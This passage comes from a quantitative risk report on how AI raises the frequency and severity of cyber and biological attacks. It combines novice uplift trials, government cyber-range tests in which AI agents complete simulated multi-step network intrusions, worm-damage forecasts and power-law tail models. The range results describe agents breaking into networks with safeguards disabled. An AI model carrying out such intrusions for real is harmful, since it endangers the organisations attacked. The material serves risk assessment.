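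AI helped novices most on the first tasks in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. If p is the product of the success probabilities of each step, this early help adds little to p when a later step remains a bottleneck. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. Clymer and colleagues try to measure this kind of lost time.

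These results were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, where the human participants had been given up to eight, and the total cost was less than $20. The agent needed only simple instructions and a person to step in when a process hung. Anyone able to install it could now complete chains that had defeated nearly everyone using a 2025 chatbot. The near-zero uplift on the harder chains showed that some step still blocked people, but it couldn't show how close AI was to getting them past it.

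The best evidence from biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used the internet alone, and the other also used leading language models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

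The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting p to about a quarter of its value or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The same counts give a 95% interval for the difference in success rates that runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This is evidence against the large jump in Righetti's scenario, in which a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people to succeed. However, his scenario has different participants, tasks and time limits, and the trial used models from mid-2025.

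The group with language models made better intermediate progress, leading on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. It was not ahead on the final completion of molecular cloning, one of the core tasks, where the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. This pattern is consistent with AI helping with most steps but not with a bottleneck, although so few people finished that chance could also explain it.

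In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, well below the 2.9 (1.42³) you would get by multiplying the gains from three such tasks in a row. One likely reason is that the same able people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI, so the gains on separate tasks don't multiply.

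AI helps much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. Using that result for the success rate of a laboratory step would probably overstate p by a lot.

### Models attacking simulated networks

AISI also tests what AI agents can do without a human attacker, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the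 same Anthropic model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Month of report, 2026 | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
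| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. Even 12 in 12 is compatible with a rate as low as 74%.

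When an attack has many steps, p is very sensitive to the reliability of each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%.

In practice, some steps are much harder than others. When Mythos Preview first solved the range, it completed 22 steps on average, which means its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Researchers sometimes score partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, groups the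 32 steps into nine milestones. Partial scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't proportional to risk. If the harm depends on the last step, a model's score can rise while p stays at zero.

Results also depend on how much computing the model uses. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A range result is therefore one point on a curve like p(t), with computing instead of the novice's time as the variable.

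### From the test to the world

A success rate in a range covers only the steps that the range includes. Suppose a model solves a range every time, but an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a real network and a 30% chance of avoiding the security team afterwards. Then p is 6%.

Both of those steps were largely missing from AISI's tests. In The Last Ones, the model starts with network access, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the goal was to obtain one administrator credential, which causes no harm by itself.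 According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Avoiding detection may be the step where AI has improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. If an attack needed one task of each kind, and each step succeeded at these average rates, p would rise from 41% to 52%. Because the other two rates are already at 100%, any further uplift would have to come almost entirely from evasion.

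A test can also understate p. Real attackers choose their targets, and the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones. A skilled person guiding the agent could also improve its results, but AISI didn't measure that. The laboratory trial could overstate or understate p for similar reasons. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build in secret, but they ended the work after eight weeks.

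The multiplier measured in a test may apply to real attacks better than the success rate does. If the steps outside the test succeed with probability q, and AI doesn't affect them, then q lowers p by the same factor with and without AI and cancels out of the ratio. A tool that doubles success in the test would also double it in real attacks, however small q is. The true multiplier is larger if AI also helps attackers get in, and smaller if AI agents set off more alarms than human attackers do.

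But a multiplier can't be calculated from a range with no human control group, because it depends on how often the attacker would have succeeded without AI. A novice who could never have completed the 32 steps goes from a success rate near zero to whatever the agent achieves. An expert who could already complete them gains little in p but saves about 20 hours of work on each attack, so most of his uplift comes from a higher N.

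## More harm per successful attack

Raising N or p multiplies the frequency of attacks by the same factor at every level of harm, but changing the severity distribution S(x) can affect one part of the risk curve much more than another. "Higher severity" can mean at least four different changes.

### Four changes to the curve

In the simplest case, every successful attack does c times as much harm. An attack now reaches x if it would have reached x/c before, so

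λ′(x) = λ(x/c)

On logarithmic axes, the curve moves right by log c and keeps its shape. Slower recovery could have this effect. If AI helped attackers do damage that took twice as long to repair, a $2 million outage would cost $4 million and a $200 million outage would cost $400 million. Where the tail is straight, this shift looks the same as multiplying attack frequency by c^α.

AI could instead make large attacks more common relative to small ones, which lowers the tail exponent from α to a smaller value α′. If the tail starts at harm u, then above u

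λ′(x) = λ(x) · (x/u)^(α − α′)

The curve rotates upwards around u, so the increase grows with x. Faster spread could cause this. Suppose an attack starts with $1 million of harm, the harm doubles every 24 hours, and defenders have about a 65% chance of stopping it in each 24-hour period. The attack has a 35% chance of reaching $2 million and a 12.5% chance of reaching $4 million, which matches the invented country's curve with α = 1.5. If AI cuts the doubling time to 20 hours and defenders are no quicker, the attack has a 42% chance of surviving each doubling, and α falls to 1.25. If defenders also stopped attacks at a rate one fifth higher, α would stay at 1.5.

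The largest possible harm, M, could also rise. For a power-law tail that starts at $1 million and ends at M, with all amounts in millions of dollars,

S(x) = (x^(−α) − M^(−α)) / (1 − M^(−α))

up to M, and S(x) is zero beyond it. The curve follows a straight line at first, then bends down and drops to zero at M. Raising M moves the drop to the right and leaves the rest almost unchanged. AI might do this by letting attackers into larger organisations, or by finding flaws in software that more organisations use.

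How much a higher limit raises expected annual harm depends on the exponent α. In the invented country, raising the limit from $1 billion to $10 billion increases expected annual harm by only 2%, from $29.1 million to $29.7 million. If α were 0.5, the same change would more than triple the mean severity, from $32 million to $100 million.

Finally, AI could add a new class of attack, with its own curve:

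λ′(x) = λ(x) + λ_new · S_new(x)

If the new attacks are rare and very harmful, the left of the curve hardly changes, while the right gains a raised shelf before falling again. Suppose the invented country suffers such an attack once in 200 years on average, and it always costs at least $500 million, with α = 1.5 above that. The table compares this with doubling the harm of every attack and with lowering α to 1.25, in events per year:

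| Harm of at least | Baseline | Every attack twice as harmful | Tail exponent 1.25 | New class added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.26 |
| $25m | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| $100m | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| $1bn | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 |
| Expected annual harm | $30m | $60m | $50m | $37.5m |

The new class of attacks adds the least to expected annual harm and the most to the frequency of billion-dollar attacks, while doubling the harm from every attack does the opposite. An estimate of average severity therefore can't show how much more likely a disaster has become.

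### How heavy the tails already are

The harm AI adds depends on the tail of the severity distribution before AI. The evidence on terrorism goes back furthest. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 10,878 attacks since 1968 that injured or killed at least one person. It fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people and got an exponent of 2.38 (standard error 0.06). That exponent applies to the probability of exactly x deaths. The probability of at least x deaths falls one power more slowly, so its exponent, α, is 1.38.

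With this exponent, about one in 1,800 of the attacks in the tail would kill at least 2,749 people, the paper's figure for New York on 11 September 2001. Among 547 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 26%. This supports the paper's claim that the attack belonged to the same distribution as smaller ones and was not a statistical outlier.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) recounts how Clauset and colleagues explain the power law by a contest between terrorists and states over which planned attacks go ahead. In this model, larger attacks are exponentially less likely to happen, and the power law's exponent depends only on two exponential rates, as it does for the spreading attack above. If AI changed either rate, it would change the exponent. But the paper also sets out a rival explanation, in which severity follows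 the sizes of terrorist cells that merge and break apart, so we can't assume that AI would affect the tail in this way.

Researchers usually measure the harm of a data breach by the number of personal records stolen. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. They found α = 0.7 ± 0.1 for breaches above about 70,000 records. The rate of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same throughout, so the threat grew almost entirely through frequency.

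The pattern then reversed. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. The frequency of these large breaches was nearly flat, while the exponent α fell from 0.57 to 0.37. They also detected an upper limit on breach size, which had reached about 200 million records and was still growing. Their model gives a mean of 3.1 million records per large breach if the exponent and limit are fixed for the whole period, and about twice that with the 2015 values. Putting their parameters into the formula for a capped tail shows that the lower exponent alone would raise the mean to 4.9 million, and the higher limit raises it further to 6.3 million.

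Modern AI models can't have caused this change, since it happened years before they existed. If breaches become more severe in the coming years, that alone won't show that AI is the cause.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) models breaches caused by hacking in the United States and proposes α = 0.35 for breaches of 10,000 to 10 billion records. Frequency and severity both rose. The expected number of incidents grew exponentially, and the tail was heavier after 2014 than before 2010.

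These studies also suggest how losses might change if AI let attackers into larger organisations. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses rise with the number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation with ten times as many employees would have largest losses about 20 times as high. Wheatley and colleagues measured size by market value and found that severity grows with the power 0.6, so ten times the market value would mean about four times the severity. These are correlations between the size of existing victims and their losses, so they don't show that an attacker who moved to a larger target would take correspondingly more.

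A model of financial harm should not use the exponents for stolen records directly. If the cost of a breach grew with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.5 for records would become 1.0 for dollars. Large breaches probably cost less per record, because the victim needs only one investigation and one repair, so the tail for dollars is probably lighter than the tail for records.

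### Power law or lognormal

Researchers disagree even about the shape of the tail. The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, which bends downwards on logarithmic axes where a power law stays straight. Clauset and colleagues rejected the lognormal for terrorist attacks. Maillart and Sornette tested another bending curve, the stretched exponential, and found that for thefts of more than 70,000 records, it fitted no better than the simpler power law. Below that size the power law failed, which they attributed partly to missing reports of small thefts. The 2019 breach model sets its exponent between the best power-law fit and the best lognormal fit.

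The two shapes can give similar frequencies over the range of past events but very different ones beyond it. Consider a lognormal curve that gives the same frequencies as the invented country's curve at $4 million and $100 million. At $25 million it gives 0.12 events a year instead of 0.08, a difference that is hard to notice in ten years of data. But the power law gives eight times as many attacks of $1 billion or more as the lognormal does, and over 400 times as many of $10 billion or more. The choice of shape can affect estimates for the largest attacks more than any AI uplift this report has considered so far.

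### Why the tail must end

When α is below 1, as for stolen records, a power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean, because each tenfold range of harm adds more to the average than the one before. But real harm is limited by the number of records, computers or people that exist, and by the value that they can lose. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a model with a finite maximum also has a finite mean.

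The limit is usually much lower than total destruction. Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to estimate this limit for worms that encrypt or wipe data in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Their main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, which North Korea and Russia respectively released in 2017. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, before a researcher found and activated a switch in its code that stopped most of the damage. At that rate, it would have infected all of the roughly 400 million potentially vulnerable computers within another thirteen hours. If each infection had cost the same, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.

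Halstead and Righetti think this is far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect, which gives defenders time to disconnect and repair the rest. The cost per computer also falls as the worm spreads, because a company may have to shut down when a tenth of its computers are infected, and infecting the others then adds little to its losses. In three scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, worms infect roughly 30 to 73 million computers and cost $85 billion to $193 billion. That is about $2,700 per computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya.

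Defences have also improved since 2017, so Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound on the damage from a worm today. If they are right, AI could increase a worm's damage tenfold from $10 billion to $100 billion, but not from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A multiplier c that applies to ordinary attacks will therefore be too high for attacks near the limit.

### Worms with and without AI

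Halstead and Righetti mainly ask how AI would change the risk from such worms. They think the bottleneck is a rare kind of exploit, code that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. They estimate that an individual professional hacker has about a 0.1% chance of developing one in a year, while a leading state has a 95% chance. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. In the AI scenario, anyone can download AI models that have no safeguards, and a study finds that these models enable 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop such an exploit with three months of full-time work.

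The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies capability by willingness to get p_i, the chance that the class launches a major worm in a given year. The expected damage from the first such worm is then

(1 − ∏(1 − p_i)) × damages

The product is the chance that no class attacks. Halstead and Righetti count only the first worm because it might lead to better defences or to imitators, and both effects are hard to predict.

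AI affects only capability in this model. The assumed range of damages is $1 billion to $150 billion with or without AI, and the survey respondents who estimated capability and willingness did not estimate damage per worm. The roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year that AI adds in the model therefore comes entirely from more frequent attacks.

Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to forecast directly the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the expected damages from all data-damaging worms that year. With AI, the median probability roughly tripled and median expected damages rose two- to fivefold. These increases could come from more worms, more damage per worm, or both.

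If AI changed only frequency, the number of worms above $10 billion and the expected damages would rise by the same factor. To check this, we have to convert the probabilities to frequencies. The experts' 41% chance with AI corresponds to 0.53 worms a year, so their frequency rises by a factor of 4.2, although the probability rises by only 3.5. Dividing expected damages by frequency then gives a rough figure for the damage per worm:

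| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with AI | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm of $10bn or more | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Such worms per year | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Expected damages per year | $15bn | $67bn | $10bn | $33bn |
| Damages per such worm | $120bn | $127bn | $195bn | $203bn |

The damage per worm rises by only about 5% in both groups, which suggests that the respondents were mostly thinking of more worms. A lower tail exponent would probably have raised expected damages by a larger factor than it would have raised the frequency of worms causing over $10 billion in damage, because the largest worms would have had the greatest increase in frequency. Scaling every worm's damage by the same factor is harder to rule out, since it can look the same as a change in frequency when the tail follows a power law.

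This calculation divides the medians of separate questions, which need not come from the same people, and it assumes that worms costing over $10 billion cause all the damage. Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the survey's first wave, which asked for the probabilities. Halstead and Righetti also consider the baseline damages implausibly high, because worms that cost over $1 billion have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009. The respondents' figures imply that a typical large worm would be about as bad as the worst Lloyd's scenarios. The ratios could still be about right if both columns are exaggerated by the same factor, but we can't tell that from the survey.

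Some respondents thought that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause massive damage by accident, because they aim poorly. Halstead and Righetti add that AI might make worms worse by removing mistakes such as WannaCry's off switch, helping people who want to do as much damage as possible, and finding flaws that have no patch yet. NotPetya's creators designed it to hurt Ukraine, and Microsoft had released patches before either worm appeared. An attacker who wanted worldwide damage and used an unknown flaw could therefore have started with many more vulnerable computers. None of these possibilities affects the damage range in the risk model.

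### More worms can look like worse cyberattacks

Whether AI changes frequency or severity also depends on which attacks the curve covers. Suppose the new class of attack in the invented country consists of worms, and AI triples their frequency from 0.005 to 0.015 a year. On a curve for worms alone, only the frequency changes. On a curve for all cyberattacks, the number of successful attacks rises by only 0.1%, but their average severity rises by 40%, from $3.7 million to $5.2 million. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that AI had made attacks more harmful, even though each worm and each ordinary attack does no more damage than before.

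The worm study therefore supports two descriptions of AI uplift. AI makes worms more frequent, which makes the tail of the severity distribution for all cyberattacks heavier. A model of national cyber risk that used a single severity distribution and multiplied N by three would get both small and large attacks wrong.

Forecasts for a single level of harm are even less informative. In GovAI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose fivefold, to 1.5%, when experts assumed that AI had gained several hypothetical capabilities. That rise could mean five times as many epidemics, or the same number of deadlier epidemics, more of which pass 100,000 deaths. A second forecast at, say, 10 million deaths would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

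### Little direct evidence on AI and severity

Almost all the evidence on AI uplift is about whether an attack succeeds. Trials with people and tests on simulated networks measure completed tasks, and the simulations end before any victim loses money. Neither can show whether an AI-assisted attack would spread further or cause damage that takes longer to repair.

The published models that include a severity effect base it on judgement. Righetti's virus-discovery scenario raises mean deaths per epidemic fourfold, but no experiment has measured that factor. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in a risk model, and their answers varied especially widely for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) discusses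 how AI could affect the company's risk models for insurers. It mentions a setting that raises attack frequency but no corresponding one for severity.

Estimates of historical losses are a poor baseline for measuring a change in harm. Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's total cost that explained its method. It put direct losses at eight companies at $1.8 billion and losses among their customers at $7.3 billion. Halstead and Righetti's own calculation, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives a total of $2.6 billion. For SoBig, a worm from 2003, estimates at one congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. If AI doubled the harm done by a worm, errors of this size could easily hide the increase.

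AI could also reduce severity. Defenders can use it to write patches faster and to find flaws in software before releasing it, although Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage in the first weeks or months, while users are still installing the patches. Newcomers who depend on AI may also do less damage per attack than the states that released WannaCry and NotPetya. The worm model in effect sets c to 1, which is a reasonable starting point only if the analyst also tries higher and lower values.

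## Five curves with the same expected annual harm

Two risk models can both have AI tripling expected annual harm and still differ by a factor of 200 in how often a $10 billion attack happens. To illustrate this, the invented country still has ten successful attacks a year that cost at least $1 million each, a tail exponent α of 1.5 and expected annual harm of $30 million. Attackers now make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 1% of them, instead of making 200 and succeeding in 5%, but this change leaves the curve the same.

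### Five ways to reach $90 million

Each of these changes triples expected annual harm:

- Attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Ten successful attacks become 30, and their mean harm stays at $3 million.
- The success probability rises from 1% to 3%. This also gives 30 successful attacks with a mean of $3 million.
- Every successful attack does three times as much harm. There are still ten a year, but each costs at least $3 million and the mean is $9 million.
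- The tail exponent falls to 1.125. A power law that starts at $1 million has a mean of α/(α − 1) million dollars, and setting this equal to 9 gives α = 9/8.
- A new class of attack appears, and each one costs exactly $10 billion. To add $60 million a year, these attacks must happen 60/10,000 = 0.006 times a year, or once in 167 years.

Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the formula for the mean, using an exponent one higher than α here.

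In the next table, x is in millions of dollars, and the last four columns give the number of attacks a year that cost at least the amount shown.

| Change | λ(x) | $10m | $100m | $1bn | $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10·x^(−1.5) | 0.316 | 0.01 | 0.000316 | 0.00001 |
| Attempts × 3 | 30·x^(−1.5) | 0.949 | 0.03 | 0.000949 | 0.00003 |
| Success × 3 | 30·x^(−1.5) | 0.949 | 0.03 | 0.000949 | 0.00003 |
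| Harm × 3 | 10·(x/3)^(−1.5) | 1.64 | 0.052 | 0.00164 | 0.000052 |
| Exponent 1.125 | 10·x^(−1.125) | 0.750 | 0.0562 | 0.00422 | 0.000316 |
| New class | 10·x^(−1.5) + 0.006 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.00601 |

At baseline, the country suffers an attack of $10 billion or more once in 100,000 years. That interval falls to about 33,000 years with three times as many attempts, 19,000 years if every attack does three times the harm, 3,200 years with the lower exponent, and 166 years with the new class.

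Expected annual harm alone doesn't show any of these differences. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use it as the overall measure of risk for each of nine types of cyberattack. They also estimate how much of the increase in risk comes from the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success probability and the damage per attack, and find that all four contribute. Even this breakdown can't give the frequency of $10 billion attacks, because any of the last three changes in the table could triple average damage.

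### Where the curves cross

Because expected annual harm is the area under the curve, two different curves with the same expected annual harm must cross somewhere.

The curve for the lower exponent meets the curve for tripled attempts where

10·x^(−1.125) = 30·x^(−1.5)

Dividing both sides by 10·x^(−1.5) gives x^0.375 = 3, so x = 3^(1/0.375) = 18.7, or about $19 million. Tripling the attempts produces more attacks than lowering the exponent below that amount, and fewer above it. The curve for tripled harm is 3^1.5 times the baseline instead of 3 times, so the curve with the lower exponent overtakes it only where x^0.375 = 3^1.5, which is at x = 3^4, or $81 million.

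Tripled attempts and tripled harm also cross, near $2.1 million. Tripling the attempts adds many small attacks, while tripling the harm leaves no attack below $3 million. The curve for the new class starts near the baseline and stays almost flat at the right, so it passes tripled attempts at about $223 million, tripled harm at $366 million and the lower exponent at $674 million. The worst of the five changes therefore depends on how large an attack one worries about:

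| Harm of at least | Change that produces the most attacks |
|---|---|
| Up to $2.1m | Attempts × 3 or success × 3 |
| $2.1m to $81m | Harm × 3 |
| $81m to $674m | Exponent 1.125 |
| $674m to $10bn | New class |
| Above $10bn | Exponent 1.125 |

The last row is partly an artefact of assuming that every attack in the new class costs exactly $10 billion, which puts the curve back at the baseline at $11 billion. If the attacks varied in size, the curve would fall more gradually.

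### How much of the average comes from the largest attacks

The part of a power-law tail above x is also a power law, starting at x, so attacks with harm above x have a mean harm of x·α/(α − 1). Multiplying this mean by their frequency λ(x) and dividing by expected annual harm gives their share of that harm, x^(1 − α). Newman derives the same formula for the share of wealth that the richest people own.

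At baseline, attacks above $10 billion contribute 10,000^(−0.5), or 1%, of expected annual harm. With α at 1.125, they contribute 10,000^(−0.125), or 32%, and their contribution rises from $0.3 million to $28.5 million a year. These attacks happen once in 3,200 years and cost $90 billion on average, so nobody could check their contribution against experience. Their share stays at 1% if the number of attempts or the success rate triples, and rises to 1.7% if harm per attack triples. With the new class of attacks, those of $10 billion or more contribute 67%.

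The result for the lower exponent is also sensitive to small errors in α. Expected annual harm would be $110 million if α were 1.1 instead of 1.125, and $77 million if it were 1.15. Errors of the same size around the baseline exponent of 1.5 would change the $30 million by only about $1 million. Estimating the average directly from past losses is no easier, because the standard error of a sample mean is infinite for any α up to 2, as *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* points out for electricity blackouts.

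The same paper (2025) warns that the mean is therefore hard to estimate accurately even when α is between 1 and 2, as it is for all the curves in the example.

### Trading harm against frequency

In the table, tripling the harm raises the frequency by the same factor, 5.2, at all four levels. This is a general property of power laws. If λ(x) = A·x^(−α) and every attack then does c times as much harm, the new curve is

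λ(x/c) = A·(x/c)^(−α) = c^α · A·x^(−α) = c^α · λ(x)

Scaling harm by c therefore has the same effect on the tail as scaling frequency by c^α. Tripling the harm has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by 3^1.5, or about 5.2, when α = 1.5, and by about 3.4 when α = 1.125.

The two curves match only from $3 million up, where both follow the power law. If attempts rose 5.2 times, the country would have 52 successful attacks a year. Ten would cost at least $3 million, the same number as when harm per attack triples, but the other 42 would be smaller and would add $66 million a year. Expected annual harm would be $156 million instead of $90 million. Someone could tell the two cases apart only with a record that includes attacks below $3 million.

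Insurers have met this problem in practice. In *When Inflation Causes No Increase in Claim Amounts*, Brazauskas, Jones and Zitikis (2009) describe a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that was told only about losses above a fixed threshold. It looked for inflation in the size of these losses and found none. To reproduce this result, Brazauskas and colleagues simulated ten years with about 1,000 losses a year, α = 2 and 5% annual inflation, and recorded only losses above five times the initial minimum. The average recorded loss showed no clear trend, but the number of recorded losses rose from 37 to 92.

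They estimated the inflation rate from those counts at 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 6.5%, but they had to assume that the underlying number of losses had not grown. An analyst of AI uplift can't assume this about attacks, because a rise in attempts is one of the explanations he wants to test.

### Where the equivalence fails

Newman proves that the power law is the only distribution that keeps its shape when the scale changes. For any other severity distribution, tripling the harm multiplies the frequency by a factor that depends on the level of harm. The table shows these factors for the example's power law, for the lognormal curve from the previous section that matches it at $4 million and $100 million, and for a power law with a $10 billion limit.

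| Harm of at least | Power law | Lognormal | Power law with a $10bn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| $100m | 5.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| $1bn | 5.2 | 18 | 5.3 |
| $9bn | 5.2 | 42 | 30 |

The lognormal curve gets steeper as it falls, so shifting it to the right raises it by a larger factor at higher levels of harm, which no single increase in attempts could do. How fast the curve steepens depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) fits lognormal tails to data from five electricity utilities. For four of them, σ is about 4, and the curve is close enough to a straight line for the equivalence to hold roughly. For the fifth, σ is 1.39, and the lognormal in the table has a σ of 1.66, so both curves bend noticeably.

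With the $10 billion limit, the factor stays near 5.2 until harm gets close to the limit. Tripling the harm of every attack also raises the limit to $30 billion, which allows attacks that no number of extra attempts could have produced. If the limit stays at $10 billion and the new curve bends down to it in the same way, the equivalence still holds.

For terrorism, choosing a power law over a lognormal raises the expected number of very large attacks about as much as tripling the total number of attacks would. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) forecast the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gave 46% and the lognormal 19%. These probabilities correspond to 0.62 and 0.21 expected attacks of that size, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio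 is nearly the same in their scenarios with 400 and 10,000 attacks a year.

Clauset's earlier study with Young and Gleditsch had rejected the lognormal, but this later analysis found that the data were not enough to choose between the two. In the actuarial literature, *Reinventing Pareto fits for all losses small and large* notes that a lognormal may have too light a tail and so underestimate the expected loss, while Reichle and Yonkunas discuss evidence that a power law may overstate the tail.

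### What the example assumes

The example assumes that attempts, success and harm are independent, that AI changes only one of them at a time, and that harm follows a power law starting at $1 million with no upper limit. It also requires α to be above 1 so that expected annual harm is finite.

Real cyber losses may violate that last condition. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined monetary losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 and found exponents mostly below 1, regardless of business sector. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber events that each hit several organisations. It measured size by a weighted count of victims and estimated an exponent of 0.74. At that exponent, an event ten times as large is 5.5 times as rare,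 compared with 32 times in the example's baseline and 13 times with α at 1.125. Dollar losses may behave differently from victim counts, and a lognormal or a power law with a gradual cut-off fitted the data about as well.

Exponents this low make an upper limit on the harm from a single attack necessary. A limit also matters in the example, but mainly for two of the five changes. The next table gives expected annual harm with a limit, in millions of dollars. The $150 billion row uses Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound for a worm. In the last row, attacks in the new class cost $1 billion each.

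| Largest possible harm | Baseline | Attempts or success × 3 | Harm × 3 | Exponent 1.125 | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| $150bn | 29.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 69.7 | 89.9 |
| $10bn | 29.7 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 61.5 | 89.7 |
| $1bn | 29.1 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 35.1 |

With a $10 billion limit, lowering the exponent α to 1.125 only doubles expected annual harm. Tripling it would require lowering α to about 1.01.

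Past attacks are unlikely to show where the limit is. Taleb and Cirillo point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) that a tail with a remote limit looks almost the same as one without a limit until harm gets close to it. With α at 1.125, a $10 billion limit lowers the frequency of attacks above $100 million by less than 1% but removes almost a third of expected annual harm.

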